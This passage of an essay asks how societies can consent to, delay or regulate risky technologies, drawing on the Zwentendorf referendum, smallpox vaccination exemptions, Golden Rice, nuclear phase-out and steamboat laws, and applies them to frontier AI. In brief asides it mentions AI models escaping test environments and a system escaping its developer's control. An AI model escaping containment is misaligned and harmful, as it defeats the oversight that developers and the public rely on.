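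This seems the best of the three positions, but frontier AI would have trouble meeting its standard. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, whereas an AI company in California may endanger a farmer in Kenya who poses no comparable risk to it. A fair exchange would have to benefit her personally, such as through better medical care or a higher income, and not just raise average world income. If the harm were irreversible, nobody could compensate her later.

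It also matters who judges whether the exchange is fair. The farmer might gain on paper and still reasonably prefer to be left alone. If someone else can overrule her by pointing to the benefits, her right gives her little protection, but if she can always refuse, she has a veto again. Societies have dealt with this through procedures, sometimes letting people decide together and sometimes letting them opt out individually.

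### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Austria built its first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in the 1970s. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* reports that early in the decade more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent. Opposition spread from 1975. The government responded in 1976 with a public information campaign, but opponents filled its meetings and used them to recruit.

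Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority and could have approved the Zwentendorf nuclear plant alone, but Kreisky wanted the conservative People's Party to share the responsibility. When that failed, he called a referendum, an idea he had previously rejected. According to *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, he expected to win and to start the reactor with a public mandate.

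The People's Party then turned against nuclear power "overnight", according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, by hdgö, the national museum of contemporary history. Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. Some members of his own party also opposed the plant.

Zwentendorf's *The year 1978* records the vote of 5 November 1978 as 1,606,308 (50.47%) against starting the reactor and 1,576,839 (49.53%) for it. Turnout was 64%, so about a third of the electorate decided the matter, and the result would have been reversed if about 15,000 of them had voted the other way.

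In December parliament passed a law against the use of nuclear energy. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, it forbade any step towards new plants without first consulting the citizens. The owners kept the reactor and its 200 employees ready for another seven years in case politicians changed course. They gave up in March 1985, by which time the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. The plant never sold any electricity, though closing reactors that a country already depends on has other drawbacks.

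Kreisky and the next government both looked into starting the plant anyway, until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended the idea. Bayer argues that the political parties after Chernobyl did more to create Austria's present consensus against nuclear power than the protesters or the voters of 1978 did.

The vote was a poor measure of what Austrians thought about nuclear risk, since it was partly a vote on Kreisky. It was a much better way of deciding, because every adult citizen had an equal say and the government obeyed a result it disliked. A narrow majority is also a better basis for refusing than for approving, which is a reason to require more than 50.47% for a yes. Austrians could have reversed their refusal at another vote, but running the reactor would have left waste for later generations to guard, whatever later voters wanted.

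The vote still overrode almost half of those who took part. Austrians could not choose individually whether to have the reactor, so one side had to lose.

### Compulsory vaccination and the conscience clause

In England and Wales, an Act of 1853 made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants, and an 1867 amendment provided for prosecutions and fines. Parliament wanted to protect other people as well as the child, since an unvaccinated child could infect them. But the state was also requiring parents to expose a healthy baby to a small risk. Vaccination occasionally caused serious infections, and many parents believed the danger was far greater.

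Ross (1967), in *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853–1889*, describes the town where resistance to vaccination was most successful. Prosecutions there rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. Magistrates sent 61 people to prison between 1869 and 1884, most of whom could have paid a fine instead. The threat of punishment did not stop vaccination from falling. Doctors successfully vaccinated 3,730 of the 4,446 children born in the town in 1873, but only 1,732 of 4,819 ten years later. In March 1885 at least 80,000 people took part in a protest there.

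In Leicester, a local Act of 1879 required householders and doctors to report every case of smallpox, with fines of up to £10. Officials isolated patients in hospital, quarantined their contacts and disinfected their homes. Parents who avoided compulsory vaccination were therefore still under compulsion. They also relied on other people's vaccinations. The physician Glover, in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), found that the town revaccinated its health officers, its nurses and the other people in each patient's house.

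When smallpox returned in 1892–93, Leicester had 357 cases. Of 107 unvaccinated patients under ten, 15 died. Only two vaccinated children of that age caught the disease, and neither died, according to the Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Holborn*.

Gloucester fared far worse. *An 'arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination'* (Newsom Kerr, 2025) reports that the local authorities stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of the city's children were unvaccinated. An epidemic in 1896 killed 434 people. Doctors then carried out almost 35,000 vaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. Yet at the next election anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the council. Many residents evidently wanted the vaccine during an epidemic but did not want the law to require it.

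A royal commission concluded that vaccination was safe and effective but that the state should enforce it more gently. The Vaccination Act of 1898 exempted parents who satisfied two magistrates, within four months of the birth, that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child. In *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907*, Durbach (2002) found that most applicants came from the working and lower middle classes. Magistrates issued over 200,000 exemption certificates by the end of 1898, but in 1899, the first full year, exemptions covered only 3.5% of births.

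Official figures for England and Wales, which the health minister gave to parliament (Hansard, 1925), show that uptake rose, although many doctors had expected it to collapse.

| Year | Vaccinations per 100 births | Smallpox deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 84.7 | 2,827 |
| 1898 | 61.0 | 253 |
| 1905 | 75.8 | 116 |
| 1907 | 70.9 | 10 |
| 1912 | 50.1 | 9 |
| 1921 | 38.3 | 5 |

The conscience clause may not have caused the rise in vaccination. Doctors were campaigning for vaccination at the time, and an epidemic that killed 2,464 people in 1902 must have persuaded some parents. But uptake had been falling for years under strict compulsion, so strictness was not keeping it high. In 1907 parliament let parents claim an exemption by simple declaration instead of going before magistrates. Exemptions rose to a quarter of births, and vaccination fell steeply. The difficulty of getting an exemption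 apparently mattered a great deal. The earlier procedure had probably deterred indifferent parents, along with some sincere objectors who couldn't spare a day in court.

Smallpox kept declining after Parliament conceded a right to opt out of vaccination. Hansard (1926) gives 8,321 deaths for the 18 years to 1906 and 253 for the 18 years from 1908. This does not prove that vaccination was useless, because isolation and port inspections had improved, people still rushed to get vaccinated when smallpox came near, and the strain that spread in 1922 was very mild. Newsom Kerr remarks that one might say England "got lucky". The opt-out turned out to do little harm to other people, but Parliament did not know how much harm it would do when it conceded the right.

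### Which kind of refusal AI allows

Letting individuals opt out is better where it works, because people who disagree can each have what they want. It works only if opting out ends a person's exposure to the risk and does not push much risk onto others. Vaccination met the first condition fairly well and the second only in part. A reactor near the Danube met neither condition, so people had to decide by vote.

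Some uses of AI are easier to decline than others. Anyone can decline to use a chatbot, but a patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans, or a job applicant whose form goes to a program, can decline only if the hospital or employer keeps a human alternative. A law could require one, much as the 1898 Act created an exemption. English experience suggests that the procedure matters too, because a right to a human decision is of little use to someone who has to wait eight months for it.

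A person who refuses every AI product may still lose her job to a competitor that uses them, or have her savings stolen by a criminal with a capable model. If a system escaped its developer's control, people who had never used AI would be as exposed as its most enthusiastic users. Only collective refusal is effective against these risks. Pointing out that nobody has to use AI therefore answers someone who dislikes chatbots, but not someone who fears what the technology could do to everyone.

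### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

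Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, though a petition is weak evidence of wider public opinion. In a poll the organisers commissioned, 64% agreed with them and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

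The second condition adds to the first because the public might not want to live with superintelligence even if scientists agreed that developers could build it safely. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, and even a perfectly controllable system could cause all of these if the wrong people controlled it.

People who reject superintelligence would still have to live with its consequences, as they would with a reactor's. This weakens the objection that a majority should not forbid something safe. That objection would be strong against a ban on a novel, because people can choose not to read it.

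The statement's weakness is that it doesn't specify which public has to agree, how strong the support must be or who decides that the condition has been met. A developer could cite rising sales as evidence of buy-in, even though Americans have become no less worried about AI as they use it more.

### How a public could say yes

Polls are the cheapest evidence, but people may have thought about their answers for only ten seconds. Voters in a referendum at least know beforehand that their answer will count. But a referendum reduces a complicated choice to yes or no, and in Austria a majority in parliament normally decides whether to hold one, so a government can time it to its advantage. If "strong" approval is to mean anything, it should require more than a simple majority. For example, British Columbia required 60% support to adopt a new electoral system in 2005, and kept the old one when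 almost 58% voted for the change.

Legislatures can attach conditions and revise them, as Parliament did with vaccination in 1898 and 1907. They can also hear objectors at length. J. T. Biggs, who led Leicester's campaign, answered more than 300 questions from the royal commission. But people elect legislators for many reasons, so a vote in Congress would be weak evidence of consent to superintelligence, especially when so many Americans trust neither party to handle AI.

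A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who spend weeks or months questioning experts before making a recommendation. An assembly of 160 members produced British Columbia's electoral proposal, and in the 1970s a board of ordinary residents advised Cambridge, Massachusetts, on gene research. Assemblies can show what people think after learning more about an issue. But 160 people have no authority to give up everyone else's right not to be endangered, and whoever picks the experts strongly influences what the members learn.

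An assembly could propose terms, a legislature could turn them into law, and a referendum could approve any irreversible step. People who lost the vote would have better reason to accept the result than if a company had decided for them, provided that voters had evidence from outside the companies. If the only evidence about safety came from developers the voters did not believe, a yes vote would make the decision to take the risk more democratic without making it better informed.

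### People in other countries

In the early 1970s, about 20,000 people protested on the Austrian side of the border against a Swiss project for a nuclear plant at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Austrian town of Feldkirch. They had no vote in Switzerland, but Bayer describes how they got their own government to oppose the project. Since 1997 a United Nations treaty, the Espoo Convention, has required member states to notify and consult their neighbours about projects likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border. It gives the neighbours no veto, and its list of projects includes reactors but not AI models.

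Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would leave the other 96% exposed to a risk they had not accepted. Giving each government a veto would recreate the problem with individual consent, with about 200 veto-holders instead of eight billion. Some of those governments also do not answer to their own people.

Hansson's standard suggests a more workable rule, under which a country that goes ahead would owe the others a real share of the benefits, the safety evidence and prompt warning of accidents. If the risk is to everyone's survival, that seems too little unless the other countries also have a say in the decision, which would probably require a treaty. A country that bans a technology also has obligations if poorer countries would have gained most from it, but these are harder to specify because nobody knows in advance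 what the ban will prevent.

Refusing the technology does not free a country from other people's choices either. Austria had no working nuclear power station in 1986, but fallout from Chernobyl reached it. A small country that banned frontier AI could keep it out of its hospitals and offices, but would still depend on the US and Chinese governments for protection against the gravest risks.

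## What waiting gains and what it costs

Whoever has the authority to accept a risk for everyone can also put the decision off. Waiting delays the benefits of a good technology, and some people who needed them may die before they arrive. But it also gives society time to find out whether the technology is good. Economists have worked out ways to compare the harm of delay with the benefit of learning more.

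### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. If it is good, full use yields 10 in the first year and 90 in later years, in units such as billions of dollars. If it is bad, it yields nothing and full use does irreversible harm of 300.

| Choice | Result if good | Result if bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 100 | −300 | −20 |
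| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, adopt only if good | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale for a year, then adopt fully only if good | 91 | −30 | 54.7 |

The expected value weights each result by its probability, so adopting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A society that had to choose now or never should refuse. But if a year of research would show whether the technology is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, because society would lose only the first year's gains from a good technology and would never adopt a bad one. The option value is how much more waiting is worth than the best immediate choice. Here it is 63, because refusing is worth 0. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) traces the idea to a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher.

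Research rarely gives a complete answer. Suppose the tests raise no false alarms but miss some bad technologies. The value of waiting is then 63 minus 90 times the share they miss. Waiting is worth 45 if the tests catch 80% of bad technologies and nothing if they catch 30% or fewer.

Some harms appear only when people use the technology, so society would learn nothing about them by waiting a year. In that case, the small trial is the best choice, with an expected value of 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 30 = 54.7. This assumes that a tenth of the use causes a tenth of the harm, and that society can still stop after the trial, which gets harder as people come to depend on a technology. An engineered organism that breeds in the wild might cause all of its harm after being released in a single field. The trial would then be worth 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 300 = −26.3, and society should refuse the technology.

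Distrust affects these sums in two ways. First, people may not believe the research findings. If the only results come from a developer they think is dishonest, they will still put the risk at 30% when the year is over. Adopting would then be worth −27, so they would refuse again and would have gained nothing by waiting.

The other problem is that the developer may not want to wait. Suppose it makes the decision, keeps all the gains and bears only part of the harm. By waiting, it gives up an expected gain of 7 (a 70% chance of the first year's 10) and avoids its share of an expected harm of 90 (a 30% chance of 300). It will wait only if it bears at least 7/90 of the harm, or about 7.8%. The same threshold applies to choosing the small trial over a full launch when people can learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it.

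7.8% of 300 is about 23, so a company with less than that to lose would launch at once even if a court could take everything it owned. An optimistic developer needs a larger stake before it will wait. If it put the risk at 10%, it would have to bear at least 30% of the harm. A developer can therefore sincerely believe the risk is low and still launch much too soon for everyone else.

### Sector by sector

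A general-purpose technology can spread to some sectors years before others, so society has more choices than the example allows. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers continuing damage, and some cannot switch back. One of the paper's examples is schools that adopt language models and cannot get rid of them after finding that the models harm learning.

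| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| O, N | A sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g, G | Yearly growth of O and N | 2% for the old; 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% |
| μ | Probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly chance of the disaster arriving, if there is going to be one | 5% |
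| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage in a sector after a disaster, as a multiple of N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in their example, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain immediately. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster happens and traps the sector. The brackets contain what a trapped sector loses from then on, as a lump sum. It loses the output of the old technology, which it can't go back to, and suffers damage in excess of the new technology's output.

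Adoption should be gradual because both sides of this inequality change with time. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years and to 3% after 40. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage satisfy the inequality first, and the more dangerous ones follow. If every sector had adopted the new technology on the first day and the disaster then came, about half would be unable to switch back.

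Working the rule through with these numbers gives the share of sectors that should have adopted by each date.

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In Acemoglu and Lensman's calculations, full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growing case and almost 60 in the faster-growing one. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They took the growth rates from a McKinsey projection and got the 20% risk by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

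In the model, society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Damage grows with the technology's capability, so a trapped sector suffers more each year. Delay also matters less, because most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future. Society can still collect nearly all of it after a late start. The faster technology does have a small lead at 20 years, because it overtakes the old one sooner.

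This result depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman fix the damage at a constant amount, and faster growth then calls for faster adoption. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI do grow with capability. That is convincing for cyberattacks, since a better model makes a more dangerous attacker, but less so for schools, where a better chatbot might harm learning more or teach better.

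In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too early because they count only the damage they will suffer. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A hospital that uses AI to read scans expects its patients to sue if the AI goes wrong, whereas a social media platform may profit from disinformation that does great damage to democracy. The platform will then adopt before the hospital, even if society would prefer the reverse.

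A uniform tax on using the technology cannot correct this. It makes both of them wait longer, but the platform still goes first because it has less to lose. Such a tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that would harm society most would also suffer most themselves. Otherwise the government needs a different tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that the sector's companies ignore. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler alternative for cases where that is too complicated, a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. A sandbox can change the order of adoption, and they find that combining one with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

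All of this assumes that the government knows roughly how dangerous the technology would be in each sector. That is a strong assumption when the public distrusts the developers, because the people most likely to know are the developers.

### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows why this assumption matters. If people can discover harms only by using the technology, a society that refuses to adopt it learns nothing by waiting.

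Suppose a technology provides benefits worth 1 a year but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 a year. A society that could never learn whether it is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a year of full use would reveal any harm, and society could then stop, it should adopt the technology at any chance below 40%, because what it learns in the first year lets it make a much better decision in the second. So a government may be right to adopt the technology even if it expects a loss in the first year.

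The case for adopting quickly is weaker when adoption is irreversible. A government inclined to adopt should start on a smaller scale, to limit what it can't undo. One inclined to refuse may still want a little early use, unless it thinks harm is so likely that no good news would change its mind.

Whether people can learn about a harm through research or only through use depends on the harm. Laboratories can test drugs and building materials fairly well, but Gans doubts that they can do the same for a social media algorithm, which may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour over several years. AI developers learned of this year's model escapes from test environments through tests and internal use, without needing millions of customers. On that evidence, research can reveal at least part of the risk of losing control of a model, while the effects on jobs and schools will mostly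 appear in use. A government could therefore reasonably hold back the most capable models and still let schools try ordinary chatbots.

### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by two other MIT economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo, drops the assumption that the regulator knows as much as the developer. In the model, a company chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Society learns about the danger both as the scale increases and as time passes. The company knows everything the regulator knows and possibly much more. Its interests also differ from society's, because it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or suffers less than others if it is bad.

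The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned, how it learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy that leaves society best off in the worst case. They compare taxes, fixed limits and any other payment that depends on how far the company has scaled and when.

The best policy is a cap on how quickly the company can scale up the technology. To set it, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own evidence, including how it would change course after good or bad news. The company pays nothing for scaling up to the cap but may not exceed it. In the worked example, where the only way to learn about the technology is to use it, the cap would limit the first year to a trial at one-tenth of full use, and the regulator would lift it in the second year if the trial went well. A developer that bore 5% of the harm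 would run the trial under this cap, but would launch in full without it.

The proof is long, but its idea is fairly simple. If the company scales up to the cap, society does as well as it would under the regulator's plan. If the company stops short, it has either learned something worrying or wants to keep the scale low in case bad news arrives later. Since the company is keener on scaling than society is, any reason that makes it hold back would be enough for society to hold back too. In both cases society does at least as well as under the regulator's plan, and no policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

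A tax provides no such guarantee. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes a company that grows slightly more confident with every month that passes without an accident. It is always just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, even though society, with the same information, would have stopped long before. If the disaster is rare and extreme, such as a laboratory-caused pandemic, the possible losses have no limit. A hard cap stops the company however confident it is. Having no tax below the cap also matters, because the company then responds fully to any bad news.

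Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Companies often expect a government to give in once they have invested heavily, but a rule is more believable if the government will still want to enforce it at every stage. But the proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, so it does little to reassure the two-thirds of Americans who lack confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI.

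To run a speed limit, the regulator must be able to observe how far the company has scaled at each date and enforce the limit. It also needs its own evidence about the technology and a starting estimate of the danger. It doesn't need to know what the company believes or has found in private, which is the idea's great appeal when nobody trusts the company's word. The regulator must still judge for itself how likely the technology is to be harmful, because the "worst case" concerns only what the company might know and want.

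The scale of frontier AI is harder to measure than that of a power station. A regulator could measure it by users, computing power or scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and each would give a different cap. Counting users would miss the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic that are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones. A cap in one country also does not bind developers in another. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. With hindsight, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

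Slower adoption can also help displaced workers, even if nobody learns anything from the delay. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to retrain in a system with a limited number of places. The same number eventually lose their jobs at any speed of adoption, but faster adoption makes the queue for retraining longer, and more of them give up. In the model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26% when adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6 to go from 10% to 90% of its final level.

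This argument for delay is not decisive, because the faster path also brings the gains forward. Levy Yeyati estimates that the faster path is worth its cost if AI eventually raises labour productivity by a further 7.2% or more, and many enthusiasts expect much more. More training places would reduce the cost in most of the cases he considers, though governments would need time to create them.

### Liability instead of limits

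A government could also let developers go ahead and make them pay for any harm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, defends this approach with a model of two rival versions of a technology, either of which might be harmful. After a first period of use, society may learn that one version does harm. The government can then ban research on that version, ban its use, tax it, or hold users and suppliers liable for harm from either version.

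Banning research does worst, because people keep using the harmful version and nobody can improve it enough to make it worth its harm. A ban on use prevents that harm but also rules out an improved version. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because people will pay it only if the improved version is good enough. But the tax falls only on the version already known to be harmful, so it pushes people towards the untested version, which may be just as bad. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because anyone choosing the untested version knows that they will have to pay if it turns out to be harmful too.

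This is a good argument against banning things too readily. It also has one advantage when the developer is distrusted. The government does not have to believe anyone's predictions, because the company risks its own money on its claim that the product is safe.

But the company may not have enough money to pay damages. Gans models this problem and finds that it leads to too much use of risky technology. In the worked example, the developer would wait only if it expected to pay at least about 23 of the 300. If it thought courts would hold it responsible only one time in four, it would need to have at least about 93 to lose. Victims of leaded petrol could hardly have shown which company's lead had harmed them, and if a technology killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Gans accepts that a ban may be best when the harm is very large.

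Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's results don't settle the choice between liability and a speed limit, because their comparison leaves out payments made after the harm. Liability is better where victims can prove who hurt them and the company can afford to compensate them, as with a faulty medical program. A speed limit set in advance is much safer for irreversible harm that no company could pay for. A government can use both, and a company that stays below its speed limit should still have to pay for the harm it causes.

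### Germany's reactors

These models treat the cost of waiting as a number that somebody can supply. In a few cases researchers have tried to measure it.

Austria never came to depend on its reactor at Zwentendorf, but Germany depended on nuclear power when its government decided to give it up. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government immediately shut almost half of the country's nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022.

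In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

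In an earlier working paper version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. This number is often repeated, but it comes from the working paper and goes with its higher cost estimate.

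The researchers estimated the deaths from the extra pollution and its effect on death rates, so the individual victims can't be identified. They then converted the deaths into money using an assumed value for a life. The revision shows that the total can change a good deal, but even €3 billion a year is a large price for avoiding a risk. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

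A German who distrusted the nuclear industry might fairly doubt the accident estimates as much as the industry's other assurances, and so put the risk higher, but coal smoke would be just as deadly. Much of the harm from closing the reactors came from what replaced them. Germany could have acted on the same distrust with much less harm by closing coal plants first or building enough clean power beforehand.

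### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to Wesseler and Zilberman, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype of the rice in 1999, but no country had approved it for farmers when Wesseler and Zilberman finished their paper in 2013.

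They estimated what India had lost through the delay, assuming that farmers there could have started growing the rice in 2002. They took the benefits from an earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life-years annually, a measure that counts both early deaths and years of illness. Over ten years the loss came to about 2 million life-years, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3%.

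Wesseler and Zilberman then used an option-value calculation to estimate how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. They assumed that the fears had an even chance of proving groundless and that the government would find out after ten years on average. A dollar of feared irreversible harm then counts for about $1.63 of ordinary cost, because waiting might show that the fear was mistaken. The rice's expected net benefits were about $2.8 billion, with each healthy life-year valued at only $500, so delay was justified if the feared harm was above $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman think that this estimate of harm was far too high and blame opponents of genetic modification for it.

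Critics objected that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002 and that there were other ways to provide vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced rice breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation had slowed its development by making it too expensive to test several varieties at once. They accepted that cheap alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, but said that vitamin A deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite these alternatives.

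The critics' objection to the date is serious, because new crops often take longer than their developers expect. If the rice would not have been ready until 2007, the undiscounted loss by 2012 would be about 1 million life-years, half the original figure. Some of the delay also came from ordinary breeding work, which the estimate does not separate from the effects of regulation. But a million healthy life-years is still an enormous loss, and it fell mainly on poor children who had no part in the debate over whether to trust biotechnology companies.

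Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for frontier AI. Jarvis and colleagues knew what a reactor produces, and Wesseler and Zilberman knew roughly what vitamin A does for a child. A more capable AI model might lead to cures for diseases or mostly to better advertising, and the people most confident that it will lead to cures are often those selling it.

### The precautionary principle

Many people who favour restricting new technologies appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A stronger version forbids a technology until its developers have shown it is safe.

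The usual objection to the strong version is that it also forbids inaction. Growing Golden Rice might conceivably do irreversible harm to the environment, but not growing it leaves children irreversibly blind, so the principle would forbid both. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a version of this objection by van den Belt, who compares the principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal thought it rational to live as if God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. But a jealous Odin might also exist and punish people who worship another god, so by the same reasoning it would be rational not to live as if God exists.

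The objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which requires only that governments not use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and that their measures be worth the cost. Defenders of the strong version can add that the harms from acting and from waiting are seldom equally likely or equally hard to undo. That is often true, but anyone who argues this way is comparing the risks of acting with the risks of waiting, and is no longer relying on the principle to decide.

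Whether waiting is better depends partly on when the gains come. In the worked example, waiting was clearly right because most of the gains came later. With a vaccine in an epidemic, most of the gains come early. If a good technology yielded 90 in the first year and 10 afterwards, waiting would be worth only 7. If, in addition, the possible harm were 200 instead of 300, adopting at once would be worth 10 and the small trial 7.3.

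## How steam power, electricity and motor cars were handled

Nobody made calculations like these before steam power, electricity and motor cars spread, and no legislature voted on whether to adopt any of them in general. Companies sold boats, lamps and cars, people bought them, and governments usually stepped in only after deaths from a particular use had caused an outcry. Many people distrusted both the machines and those who ran them, much as many Americans now distrust AI and its developers.

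### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came nine years later, near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 explosions on western rivers over the next three decades. Passengers blamed ignorant or drunken engineers. The owners distrusted the government, and when the Treasury sent two investigators in 1830, owners and officers refused to help them.

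The best-known history, John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), argues that Americans opposed any government interference in private business until boiler explosions changed their minds. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) checked Burke's sources and found little support for part of this. According to Burke, owners told the investigators that the government had no right to interfere, but in his letter the Treasury Secretary mentioned only that they refused to cooperate. A congressional committee in 1832 seems to have worried more that Congress didn't know enough about boats to write good rules.

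Some people believed that water in a hot steam boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that adding water to an overheated boiler raised the pressure. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested these ideas between 1831 and 1836 with about $1,500 of federal money, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved both and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. It also sent Congress a draft law that would have required pressure tests and a minimum metal thickness.

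Congress did not pass a steamboat safety law until July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law left out nearly all of the Franklin Institute's technical advice.

### Why the first law failed

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected twice a year. The owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector and then paid the inspector five dollars. The Act specified no test, and the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use".

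Steamboats travelled through many judges' districts, so an owner could go to whichever inspector was most lenient. A strict inspector would lose the five-dollar fee to someone else. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents collected complaints about the law, including that the inspections had become little more than a useless tax.

Congress had also relied on punishment. An engineer or captain whose negligence killed someone could face ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But juries would not convict men of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Mashaw reports only eighteen federal prosecutions in the first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

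Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Gans found this weakness in liability as a substitute for regulation. The Commissioner even heard that the threat of lawsuits had driven responsible owners out of the business and left it to worse ones.

Some of the technical rules Congress did include were mistakes. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which in some conditions may have set off an explosion. It also made owners replace hemp rudder ropes with iron rods or chains, which made the boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

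### The second law

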